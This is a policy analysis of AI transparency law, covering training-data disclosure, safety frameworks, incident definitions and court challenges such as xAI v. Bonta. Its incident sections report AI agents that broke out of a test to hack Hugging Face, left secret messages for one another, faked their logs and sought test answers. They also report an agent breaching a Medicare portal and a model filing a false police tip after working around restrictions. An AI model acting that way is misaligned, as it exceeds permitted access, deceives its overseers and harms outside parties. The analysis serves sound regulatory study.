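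The novelist's personal website might appear among the 2 million domains. If Northgate were a small firm, it would list only 1,000 domains, and her site would almost certainly be missing.

### The drafter's choices

Warso and colleagues, from Open Future and the Mozilla Foundation, drafted a fuller form in June 2024, before the official template existed. They revised it that September after further advice from experts, according to Open Future's *Towards Robust Training Data Transparency* (2024). Under the original version, developers would have to disclose the total size of the data and each dataset's name and percentage of the total. They would also identify their licensors and state whether each licence is exclusive. Finally, they would describe the legal basis for using personal data, steps to anonymise it, the recruitment of crowdsourced data workers, and the methods and cut-off points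 used to filter data.

With this form, a reader would learn that Heron used 12 trillion tokens, that the collection of novels made up about 0.1% of them, and which three publishers had sold it text. The official template would require a longer list of domains, though, with 2 million names for Heron. The blueprint requires the top 5% of domains or 100,000 domains for each type of content, without specifying which limit prevails, so Heron would list either 1 million or 100,000. But the blueprint's list is weighted, so readers could see which sites mattered most.

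The blueprint's main drawback is that its percentages and filtering cut-offs would show competitors much of how a model's training data was put together. The European Commission deliberately left the exact mix out of its template. Authors mostly need names, so a drafter could require developers to publish the name of each dataset and licensor, and to send the percentages and filters only to the regulator. This would limit researchers, who need the proportions to study how data affects a model's behaviour.

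The choice between exact figures and bands matters less than it seems. Exact token counts are hard to compare unless developers divide text into tokens in the same way, so the blueprint also requires information about that process. Bands are adequate for a public document, but they should be much narrower than the EU's. If each band's upper limit were twice its lower limit, readers could tell 12 trillion tokens from 40 trillion, but competitors still wouldn't know the exact figure.

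One filing per family of models saves work and spares readers repeated text. The EU's approach of one summary for the base model and a short supplement for each version is sensible if the links work and the original summary exists. California's duty applies to each system or service, which may combine several models. Developers there could reasonably describe the data for all the models together, leaving readers unable to tell which data went into which model.

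A fixed form makes omissions visible because a blank box is easier to notice than a missing paragraph. It also lets a researcher compare 50 developers without interpreting an essay from each. But developers may find new kinds of data that the form's designers didn't foresee. The EU's template has an "other sources" category for this, and the Commission can revise the template without a new law, whereas California's legislature would have to amend its list.

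Both laws have developers publish on their own websites, and neither creates a central registry. Anyone who wants to know which developers have failed to publish must visit each website, and a developer could quietly rewrite an old answer. The EU template reduces that risk by requiring links to earlier versions of the summary, but section 3111 does not. A public registry that dated and kept every filing would address both problems at little cost. Developers could still post a copy wherever they distribute the model.

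The two laws also differ in when they require an update. The EU requires one when a developer trains on new data, while California requires one after a substantial modification, which Perkins Coie explains is a material change in what the system does. Northgate could probably add 100,000 novels to Heron's training data without a new filing in California if the model worked much as before. The EU trigger suits a law about data better, and its six-month interval spares developers from filing after every small addition.

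### Letting rights holders ask about their own works

Even with the blueprint, the novelist could not be sure whether Northgate had used her book. The AI Office won't check for her, because the European Commission has ruled out checking summaries work by work. Some legislators have therefore proposed that developers answer individual rights holders, which amounts to the membership access described earlier.

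The most developed proposal is the US Senate's *TRAIN Act* (2025), a bipartisan bill. It would let a copyright owner request a subpoena from the clerk of any federal district court by filing a sworn declaration that she believes in good faith that a developer trained a generative model on her work. If the paperwork was in order, the clerk would issue the subpoena without a judge first weighing the evidence. The developer would then have to hand over copies of her works that it had used, or records identifying them "with certainty".

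A copyright owner could use a subpoena to ask only about her own works. She could use the answer only to protect her rights, and could not pass the material on without permission. An authorised representative could also apply, so an authors' society could act for its members. If the developer failed to comply, a court would presume that the developer had copied the work unless the developer proved otherwise. The court could also punish an owner who requested a subpoena in bad faith.

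The presumption is useful because it removes the developer's advantage from staying silent, but it establishes only copying, so the developer could still argue fair use. The bill covers "any portion" of a work without giving a rule for deciding whether an altered passage matches. It requires developers to respond "expeditiously" but sets no deadline in days, and it does not require them to keep records of what they used. A court would have to decide whether a developer that had deleted its records had failed to comply. The novelist would learn that Northgate used her book, but the bill does not require Northgate to explain how it got its copy.

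The TRAIN Act has made little progress. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), published in August, still listed it as "Introduced" in both chambers, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless the current Congress passes it. Giella (2026), in *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions*, reports that the Authors Guild and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA support it, and that rival proposals would go further and make developers liable for training on copyrighted material. The White House wants Congress to avoid anything that would affect the courts' decisions on fair use. A sponsor could answer that the bill helps copyright owners find out what developers trained on and leaves the question of fair use open.

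In Britain, the filmmaker and peer Baroness Kidron proposed a broader duty in 2025 as an amendment to the Data (Use and Access) Bill. According to Matheson's *UK's Data (Use and Access) Bill Passes the Lords Despite AI Concerns*, the amendment would have led to regulations requiring companies with links to the UK to tell copyright owners enough to identify which of their works a model had used and how the company had accessed them. The novelist would have learned both facts she needs for a claim. The amendment also covered material that a finished model looks up while answering, which the EU template leaves out. According to BCLP's *AI and Copyright* (2025), the Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator, would have had powers to enforce it.

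The House of Lords backed the proposal in May 2025, but the House of Commons rejected it. Hansard's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate* (2025) records that by 2 June Kidron was proposing only that ministers make a statement and bring forward a draft bill on the subject. Hogan Lovells' *UK Data (Use and Access) Bill copyright clauses finally agreed* (2025) reports that the final version, agreed on 11 June, instead gave the government nine months to produce an economic impact assessment.

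A separate section of the Act required the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which was published in March. The government's consultation received 11,520 responses. Most respondents wanted developers to disclose their sources, while technology companies preferred high-level commitments led by industry. The government decided to work with industry and experts on best practice first, and to let that inform any legislation.

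In August 2026 the government told supporters of a petition, Phelan's *Protect creators' rights*, that it was still considering whether a statutory duty was appropriate. In October the chair of the Commons culture committee wrote to a minister to ask when the government would publish its review of best practice and which minister was now responsible for the policy (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026).

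## Write the duty to disclose how systems are built and run

A model's training data is mostly settled by release day, but its operation keeps changing as the developer tests it, finds new faults, uses it inside the company and occasionally loses control of it. A law on operations therefore has to set when developers must report and to whom, as well as what they must report. Existing laws use four instruments: documentation that developers keep for regulators and business customers, published safety frameworks and model reports, notices and marks for users, and incident reports.

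### Documentation kept on file

Article 53(1)(a) of the AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to write technical documentation, keep it up to date, and give it to the AI Office or a national authority on request. An annex lists the minimum contents, which include the model's architecture and size, the main design choices in training, the origin of the data, the computing power used, and the known or estimated energy consumption.

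Article 53(1)(b) requires developers to give a shorter set of documents to companies that build the model into their own products. These documents mainly cover what the model can and can't do and how to connect it to other software, and they omit computing power and energy. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from both duties unless the model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk when training takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold for a frontier model.

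The EU's code of practice merges the two lists into one form, which marks whether each item is meant for the AI Office, national authorities or business customers. Companies that sign the code agree to keep old versions for ten years and normally to answer a business customer's request for more information within 14 days. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta has not signed, so it must show in another way that it complies with Article 53.

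This arrangement protects secrets well and creates little work for the regulator, because the AI Office receives nothing until it asks. But a developer could wait to fill in the form until a request arrives, knowing what has happened since release. Drafters could prevent this by requiring developers to file a sealed copy on release day. The regulator would have nothing extra to read, and could later compare the sealed copy with what the developer sent. People affected by an automated decision don't receive any of this documentation, and their right to an explanation comes from other provisions.

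### Published safety frameworks and model reports

The American state laws rely more on publication. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires every large frontier developer to publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it manages catastrophic risk. The statute defines that as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model in one of three ways:

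- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The framework must cover ten topics, including the capability thresholds at which the developer considers a model dangerous, the protective measures it then applies, its use of outside assessors, and its plans for the risk that a model used inside the company will evade oversight. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

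Every frontier developer must also publish a report by the day it deploys a new or substantially modified model. The report must give the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use, along with the developer's website and a way to contact it. An ordinary product page would nearly meet these requirements. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The report need not cover computing power, energy use or the overlap between training data and tests, which are among the subjects that companies disclose least.

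SB 53 also requires large developers to follow their own frameworks or face a penalty. This makes a voluntary promise enforceable, but the developer still chooses what to promise. Northgate, for example, could write that it will "assess Heron for dangerous capabilities before release". Or it could write that two outside firms will test Heron's hacking skills and that it will delay release if Heron exceeds a stated score. The second promise is much more informative but also much easier to break, so the law gives Northgate a reason to prefer the first.

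New York tried to reduce this problem with a small change in wording. California's framework describes how a developer "approaches" each topic, while the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which rewrote the RAISE Act, requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle it. A regulator could plausibly reject a one-sentence answer under New York's wording. The amendment otherwise brought New York's law closely into line with California's, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

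The Illinois General Assembly went further by requiring a yearly audit. The auditor and the developer may hold no financial interest in each other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports whether the developer has "substantially complied". The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), no other American law requires such an audit. The audit will catch broken promises, but a developer with a vague framework will find it easy to pass. Illinois also requires large developers to supply their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, which helps researchers compare companies.

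There is a reasonable case for letting developers write their own frameworks. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. Tests written into a statute in 2025 would probably no longer suit current models. A regulator could still publish a minimum list of questions, revise it every year, and leave the answers to the developer.

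These laws also require developers to disclose much less about models they use only internally. SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a model that never leaves the company needs no public report. Late amendments to the bill removed risk assessments for internal models from the public disclosure requirements, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The state learns of these models' risks only through large developers' confidential summaries, normally due every three months. California lets a developer change that schedule by notifying the office, while New York and Illinois require the agency's agreement.

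### Notices and marks for users

Article 50 of the AI Act, most of which has applied since 2 August 2026, covers disclosure to people who use AI or encounter its output. A company that supplies a chatbot must design it so that users know they are dealing with a machine. A company whose system generates text, sound, images or video must mark the output in a form that software can detect. Businesses and public bodies that use AI must tell people when they use emotion recognition or biometric categorisation on them, and must label deepfakes. They must also label AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. People must receive the information by the time they first interact with the system or encounter its output.

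Companies had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to systems already on the market. Soares reports that deepfakes made before the rules applied need no label. The European Commission has designed three optional icons for content that involves AI in general, content made entirely by AI, and human work partly modified with AI.

The exceptions are the weak part of the drafting. No notice is required where it is "obvious" that the user is dealing with AI. Desara Dushi, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that this idea comes from the "average consumer" of EU consumer law and remains vague. A drafter could delete this exception, since a line of text at the start of a chat takes almost no effort to add. Labels for "evidently" satirical or artistic deepfakes are harder to get right. Joe McNamee of EU DisinfoLab pointed out that a post may be obvious satire where it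 first appears but not after someone reposts it elsewhere. A mark inside the file is more useful here than a caption, if it survives copying.

Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank Interface argued that AI can persuade people even when they know they are talking to a chatbot, and that a label does not show whether what the chatbot says is accurate. Article 50 can therefore achieve the narrow aim of letting people know when they are dealing with AI, but a legislature worried about manipulation would need a different rule.

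### What counts as an incident

The three state laws define a "critical safety incident" in the same way. It means any of the following:

1. unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
3. loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
4. a frontier model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

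The fourth category excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". It is the only category that doesn't require anyone to have been harmed.

The deadlines differ more than the definitions. The EU's code applies to models with systemic risk and sets separate deadlines for different kinds of harm.

| Rule | Deadline for the first report | When the clock starts | Recipient |
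|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | 15 days | When the developer discovers the incident | Office of Emergency Services |
| RAISE Act (New York, from January 2027) | 72 hours | When the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Illinois, from January 2027) | 72 hours | When the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred | The emergency management agency and the attorney general |
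| EU code of practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | When the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

All three states also require developers to warn a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The first report can be short. New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) calls for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. The developer can amend the report as it learns more, which, along with the report's short length, makes a 72-hour deadline less demanding than it sounds.

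An earlier version of SB 53 covered more incidents. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, a July 2025 press release from Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, gave "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" as examples of reportable incidents. The enacted version added the conditions about death, injury and catastrophe.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The incident rules faced their first serious test in July 2026, when AI agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal OpenAI cybersecurity test. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that the agents had exploited a software flaw to reach the internet, left one another secret messages on a message board and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the board, and 700 of them joined the attack, which was in effect an attempt to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test.

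Fortune (2026) dates the attack to 9–13 July. The public first heard of it on 16 July from the victim, Hugging Face, whose *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion by "an autonomous AI agent system" that had reached some internal datasets and credentials. OpenAI disclosed its models' involvement on 21 July. Paganini (2026), in *Reuters*, reports the news agency's finding that OpenAI noticed only after Hugging Face had contained the intrusion and someone had alerted the FBI. OpenAI and two independent research groups published technical reports on 26 August, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

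None of this happened because of SB 53. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. This is hard to dispute for the first three categories, since nobody stole OpenAI's weights, nobody was hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The fourth is less clear, because agents that fake their own logs are deceiving their developer, and a test of hacking skill is arguably not an evaluation "designed to elicit" deception. The state could still conclude that the episode did not demonstrate a materially higher risk of catastrophe, but the statute gives no guidance on how to judge that.

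The shorter deadlines in New York and Illinois would not have helped, because both states use the same definition. The July 2025 wording would not have brought the news out much earlier either. Even if it had covered the attack, the deadline of 15 days after OpenAI realised what had happened would have fallen at about the start of August, well after OpenAI's own announcement. The EU's five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches looks more promising, but OpenAI could dispute whether the code covered an internal test, or a break-in that caused none of the harms in the AI Act's definition of a serious incident.

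A rule could have revealed the problem before the attack only if it covered warning signs. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company itself concluded the behaviour had emerged in its research environment more than two months before the breach, and Mission Local adds that OpenAI detected irregular activity in May. If the law had required developers to report within 72 hours of learning that a model had got past a restriction on its access to other systems, the first report might have been due weeks before 9 July, depending on what OpenAI understood at the time. Outsiders still can't tell what it understood. OpenAI limited the independent investigators to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, and they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated the problem.

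The hack has changed some positions. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, according to Constantin (2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In August it called for the law to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Wiener told Mission Local he believes that SB 1047, his stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the hack.

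SB 53 requires a yearly review of its definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not of its definition of a critical safety incident. Newsom's spokesperson's reply to critics, that SB 53 "was designed to be updated", is therefore only partly true of the incident rules. New York and Illinois have their agencies recommend changes to any part of the law.

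### The Medicare portal and the false police tip

In June 2026 another OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it in September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

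A wider definition of an incident would not have been enough in this case, because the law also needed to require the developer to tell the victim. Under SB 53 a developer reports to California, which may forward the report to its own legislature and governor, to state agencies or to the federal government. The statute does not mention foreign governments or the owner of the system that the agent entered. Data breach laws don't fill the gap either, because they generally place the duty on the organisation that held the data, which can't report a break-in it hasn't noticed.

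When the deadline starts also matters. If OpenAI found the breach only in September, a deadline that runs from discovery would have made no difference. Such a deadline also gives developers that monitor their agents badly more time than those that monitor them well. New York's "reasonable belief" standard helps a little, because a developer can't postpone its duty by declining to reach a formal conclusion. To solve the problem, a law would have to require developers to record their agents' connections to outside systems and check those records within a fixed period.

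The third case caused the least harm and is the hardest to define. On 9 October Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Usually Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one incident in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

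A rule based on harm would not have covered the false tip, and a rule on unauthorised access might also miss it, because anyone may use a public tip form. To cover all three cases, a law would have to define an incident as an action by a model that its developer did not intend and that affects a person or computer system outside the company. The law should also apply to models below the frontier threshold. SB 53 only encourages developers to report incidents involving these less powerful models, but they can send a false tip just as easily.

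### Paperwork and candour

One objection to such a broad definition is that regulators would receive more trivial reports than they could handle. Industry groups raised a similar objection before SB 53 passed. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, quoted in Route Fifty's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* (2025), complained of "vague disclosure and reporting mandates" that would add an operational burden without adequately improving safety. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, which otherwise supports the law, warns that reporting could become a box-ticking exercise if developers must file every quarter even when nothing has changed. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law was not meant to require a report of every security breach at an AI company.

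The concern about quarterly filings is fair, and a drafter can meet it by accepting a one-line statement when nothing has changed. Incident numbers look manageable so far. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026), and a small office could read that many reports in a day or two. The total will grow as companies run more agents, and staff are scarce. Soares reports that in July the AI Office had 34 people on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. But California's problem now is that its incident rule did not cover the most prominent AI incident of the year. In *Trust but Verify*, a guide to implementing SB 53, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) say California should ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents and should decide early how to sort it.

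Two reporting schedules would keep the volume manageable. A developer would report a break-in, a loss of control or an agent's deception of its overseers within 72 hours to the regulator and anyone whose systems the model had entered. For an incident like the false tip, it would promptly tell the person affected and add a line to its next quarterly summary. The regulator could then look for patterns, such as repeated attempts to get round the same kind of restriction, without opening a case for each incident.

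A more serious risk is that disclosure discourages candour. An engineer has reason to avoid writing a frank note that may reach a prosecutor, and a company has reason to avoid looking too closely for problems. The fear has some basis, since California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in November. The state laws already offer some protection by exempting incident reports from public records requests and having agencies publish only anonymised totals once a year. They also penalise developers for failing to report an incident, but not separately for having one. However, they penalise a developer that breaks its own framework, and an honest report may be the best evidence that it did. A legislature could bar the attorney general from using the report itself to prove such a breach, while still allowing the office to prove it with other evidence.

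If other developers learn only that "three incidents" occurred last year, secrecy also prevents them from checking their own systems for the same flaw. The agencies could instead publish a technical account of each serious incident once the developer has fixed the weakness. Developers will probably resist this because, with so few of them at the frontier, readers would often guess which company was involved.

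## Answer claims of trade secrecy and compelled speech

A developer that challenges a disclosure duty in court will usually argue that complying would reveal its trade secrets. In the United States, it can also argue that the duty compels speech. American courts can block a statute if they accept either argument, because both rest on the US Constitution. European courts and regulators instead weigh secrecy against other people's rights, often case by case.

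### Which training facts can be trade secrets

American and EU law define a trade secret in nearly the same way. The information must be valuable because others don't know it, and its owner must take reasonable steps to keep it secret. The owner can sue someone who steals the secret, but not a rival who works it out independently. Owning a trade secret also doesn't excuse a company from a legal duty to disclose it. The EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive expressly leaves such duties in place.

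Developers can easily show that they take reasonable steps to protect their secrets. xAI, which makes the Grok models, describes its steps in its *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), part of its lawsuit against California's AB 2013. It says its employees sign confidentiality agreements and can access only the datasets they need, and only for as long as a project lasts.

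Value is harder to prove, and it varies from fact to fact. Developers have a strong claim for their data mix, and for filtering rules such as the quality score below which they discard a web page, because they arrive at these through costly experiments. American courts accept that a novel combination of public information can be a trade secret, so it doesn't matter that the underlying data is public.

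Sources that rivals don't know about can also qualify as trade secrets. xAI argues that any developer looking for legal text would think of the courts' own websites, but fewer might use Justia, a free legal information site. This example is weak because most American lawyers know Justia. xAI's other example, a privately assembled collection of legal briefs, is much better.

Many other facts about training are hard to call secret. Website owners can see a crawler's name in their server logs, and publishers often announce their licensing deals. A rival would learn nothing from confirmation that a model was trained on Wikipedia. xAI objects to the questions about copyrighted and personal material only if California requires more than a yes-or-no answer.

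### xAI v. Bonta and the law of takings

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. According to Simpson (2026), in *xAI v. Bonta*, the complaint called the statute "a trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". The next day xAI posted a short disclosure that, by its own account, revealed no secrets. In January it asked a federal district judge, Jesus Bernal, for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped California from enforcing the law against xAI while the case continued. To get one, xAI had to show that it would probably win.

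Its first claim was that California was taking its property. The Fifth Amendment bars governments from taking private property for public use without just compensation, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court held that this can protect trade secrets. Monsanto had given a federal agency test data to get its pesticides approved, and the ruling depended on what the company could reasonably have expected when it submitted each batch. Publishing data submitted between 1972 and 1978 could be a taking, because Congress had promised during those years to keep such secrets confidential. Publishing data from before 1972 would not be one, because Congress had made no clear promise. Publishing data submitted after 1978 would not be one either, because Monsanto knew the agency might publish it and submitted it anyway in return for permission to sell.

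Timing therefore matters for AB 2013, which covers models released since January 2022. xAI began choosing its data in early 2023, and legislators introduced the bill in January 2024. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, thinks this retroactivity could strengthen xAI's claim. California could reply that it never promised AI companies secrecy. But xAI, unlike Monsanto, had not given its data to a government in exchange for anything. A legislature can avoid most of this argument by applying its law only to data that developers collect after the law passes.

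The closest precedent for a developer's complaint is *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002). Massachusetts had required tobacco companies to report each brand's ingredients in order of quantity, and planned to publish the lists where that might benefit public health. A federal appeals court in Boston struck the law down. The lead opinion held that a state that destroys a valuable secret must show more than "a possible beneficial effect". It also rejected the argument that Massachusetts had compensated the companies by letting them sell cigarettes there. A model's data mix is fairly comparable to a brand's recipe, so a law that made the exact proportions public would be vulnerable to the same reasoning.

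But the decision doesn't bind federal courts in California, which follow the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states. The Ninth Circuit was friendlier to disclosure in an August 2025 case about an Oregon law. The law requires drug makers that raise certain prices by 10% or more to report their costs, profits and reasons for the increase. Oregon publishes the reports but withholds trade secrets unless the public interest requires disclosure. PhRMA, a drug industry group, claimed that any use of the public-interest exception would be a taking.

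Judge Koh (2025), in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi*, rejected the claim. She weighed the economic harm, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action, and found that none of the three supported PhRMA. xAI argues that this balancing test should not apply because forced publication is an outright seizure, for which a government must always pay. It also points out that Oregon decides about each secret separately, whereas AB 2013 gives developers no way to mark anything confidential. This is xAI's best point, and California could answer it by adding a procedure for confidentiality claims.

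Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026 without needing to settle these questions. According to the fullest news report, by the marketing news site PPC Land (2026), he accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found that xAI had not identified its own. The complaint never alleged that xAI's datasets were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of the company's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals". A company can't describe a secret in a public complaint without losing it, but courts accept evidence under seal, so xAI can still supply the missing details.

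### The speech claim

The First Amendment protects a company's choice to stay silent as well as its choice to speak. A disclosure law is easier or harder to defend depending on which of three tests the court applies.

| Test | Typical use | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* | Factual, uncontroversial information about a product or service | The duty is reasonably related to the state's interest and not unduly burdensome |
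| *Central Hudson*, or intermediate scrutiny | Other commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary |
| Strict scrutiny | Most other compelled speech | The law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it |

The first test comes from a 1985 case about a lawyer, Philip Zauderer. His newspaper advertisement promised clients they would owe no legal fees if they lost, but did not mention that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require him to disclose this, because an advertiser has only a minimal interest in withholding plain facts about his services.

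*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) shows how a state can lose a compelled-speech case. California had required social media companies to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The Ninth Circuit held that this made companies express a view on contested political questions, so it applied strict scrutiny and found that the law would probably fail.

In the Oregon drug case, Koh treated the required reports as commercial speech because they gave economic facts about products on sale. The law passed the intermediate test, so she did not need to decide whether the easier one applied. Judge Carlos Bea dissented on this point and would have applied strict scrutiny to the requirement that drug makers explain their pricing strategy. *What you don't know can hurt you*, a commentary on the decision, concludes that in the Ninth Circuit a duty to report to the government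 now faces strict scrutiny only if it requires a political or ideological statement.

xAI argued that AB 2013 resembled the social media law. By exempting aircraft and security systems, it said, California had favoured some ideas over others, and the state's real aim was to expose data it considered biased. Bernal disagreed. The language about bias came from a labour federation's lobbying material, he found, and nothing in the statute suggested a plan to change what models say. AB 2013 does make developers address the public directly, which usually triggers strict scrutiny, but he concluded that the disclosures were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between products. He therefore applied the intermediate test.

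xAI also claimed that no consumer could learn anything useful from facts about training data, which Bernal thought strained credulity. He was less sure whether California had demanded more than it needed, since neither side had yet produced much evidence. xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning on speech, he wrote, but had not shown that it was likely to.

The third claim was that AB 2013 is too vague to obey. xAI complained that a developer can't tell whether a "high-level summary" should be 100 words or 100 pages. Bernal noted that xAI used the word "dataset" without difficulty throughout its own complaint, and held that a list of topics can give fair warning without being exhaustive. The developers' very general disclosures suggest that a statute can pass this test and still be badly drafted.

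### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which heard argument on 18 November 2026. According to the newsletter Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, xAI told the court that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect. MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) quotes the state's reply that these facts are "classic commercial speech". Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by 28 November. Bernal has paused his own proceedings, and developers must still comply in the meantime.

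California's lawyers argue that the statute calls only for general descriptions and that xAI has not named a secret it would have to reveal. A law that demands less is easier to defend in court, but authors can learn less from it. If the state wins on that ground, it will find it harder to reject a vague disclosure later.

The Supreme Court could also change the rules. SCOTUSblog's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O'Day* lists the two questions PhRMA has asked the Court to take up from the Oregon case: whether intermediate scrutiny is enough for such reporting duties, and whether companies in "highly regulated" industries can reasonably expect to keep trade secrets at all. Law360's *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law* reports that in June 2026 the justices asked the federal government whether they should hear the case. AI developers could benefit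 even if the drug makers lose on the second question, because few rules specific to AI existed when companies chose the data for their early models.

### Which disclosures are safest

Under current American law, a factual report that a regulator keeps confidential is the safest disclosure to require. It keeps trade secrets secret, and after the Oregon decision it should survive a speech claim in the western states. Incident reports that state what happened and when fit this description well. Published yes-or-no answers and figures given in broad ranges are also fairly safe because they reveal little that a rival could use.

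Requiring developers to publish the names of unusual sources, exact proportions or filtering rules creates a serious takings risk, especially for data they collected before the law existed. The compelled speech risk is greatest when a law requires developers to state opinions. A requirement to explain how a model handles hateful or politically biased content would closely resemble the social media law that California failed to defend in court.

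Published safety frameworks fall in between. The redactions that SB 53 allows largely answer a takings claim. But the law also requires developers to describe how they think about catastrophic risk, which a developer could call a controversial subject. Sokhansanj warns that if courts adopted xAI's speech theory, it would call SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act into question. Drafters can reduce this legal risk by asking developers for tests, scores and dates, and making commentary optional.

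### The European approach

EU law has no close equivalent of the compelled speech claim. To protect trade secrets, the European Commission left the exact data mix and the names of licensors out of its template for public disclosure. The AI Office can demand much more, but the AI Act requires it to keep trade secrets confidential.

For individuals, the leading case is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which the EU's Court of Justice decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit rating company, found her not creditworthy enough. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. Dun & Bradstreet cited trade secrecy to withhold an adequate explanation.

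The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to her data. Giving her a complicated formula would not be enough, because she couldn't understand it. The company might meet this duty by telling her how much different personal data would have changed the result.

That suggestion partly avoids the problem of technical opacity. A lender can rerun its model on an applicant's details with a higher income and report the new score, even if nobody can say what each number inside the model does. The result shows which facts would have changed the outcome, but not whether the model was right to rely on them.

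The Court ruled that a company claiming trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's secrets against the person's rights and decides how much the person may see. The Court also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would endanger a trade secret, because a country can't decide the outcome of that weighing in advance.

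The ruling covers personal data and automated decisions. It would help a rejected loan applicant, but not a novelist who wants to know whether a developer trained on her book. Article 86 of the AI Act gives people affected by certain high-risk systems a similar right to an explanation, though the EU has postponed the main rules for those systems. A legislature could still use the Court's procedure in any disclosure law by requiring a developer that claims secrecy to show the material to someone independent.

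### How strong the developers' objections are

The fear of copying is most convincing for information that a rival could use at once, such as a filtering threshold. If developers had to publish such information immediately, they would have less reason to pay for the experiments that produce it. A rival that learns a supplier's name must still negotiate and pay for a licence, and the supplier may welcome a second customer.

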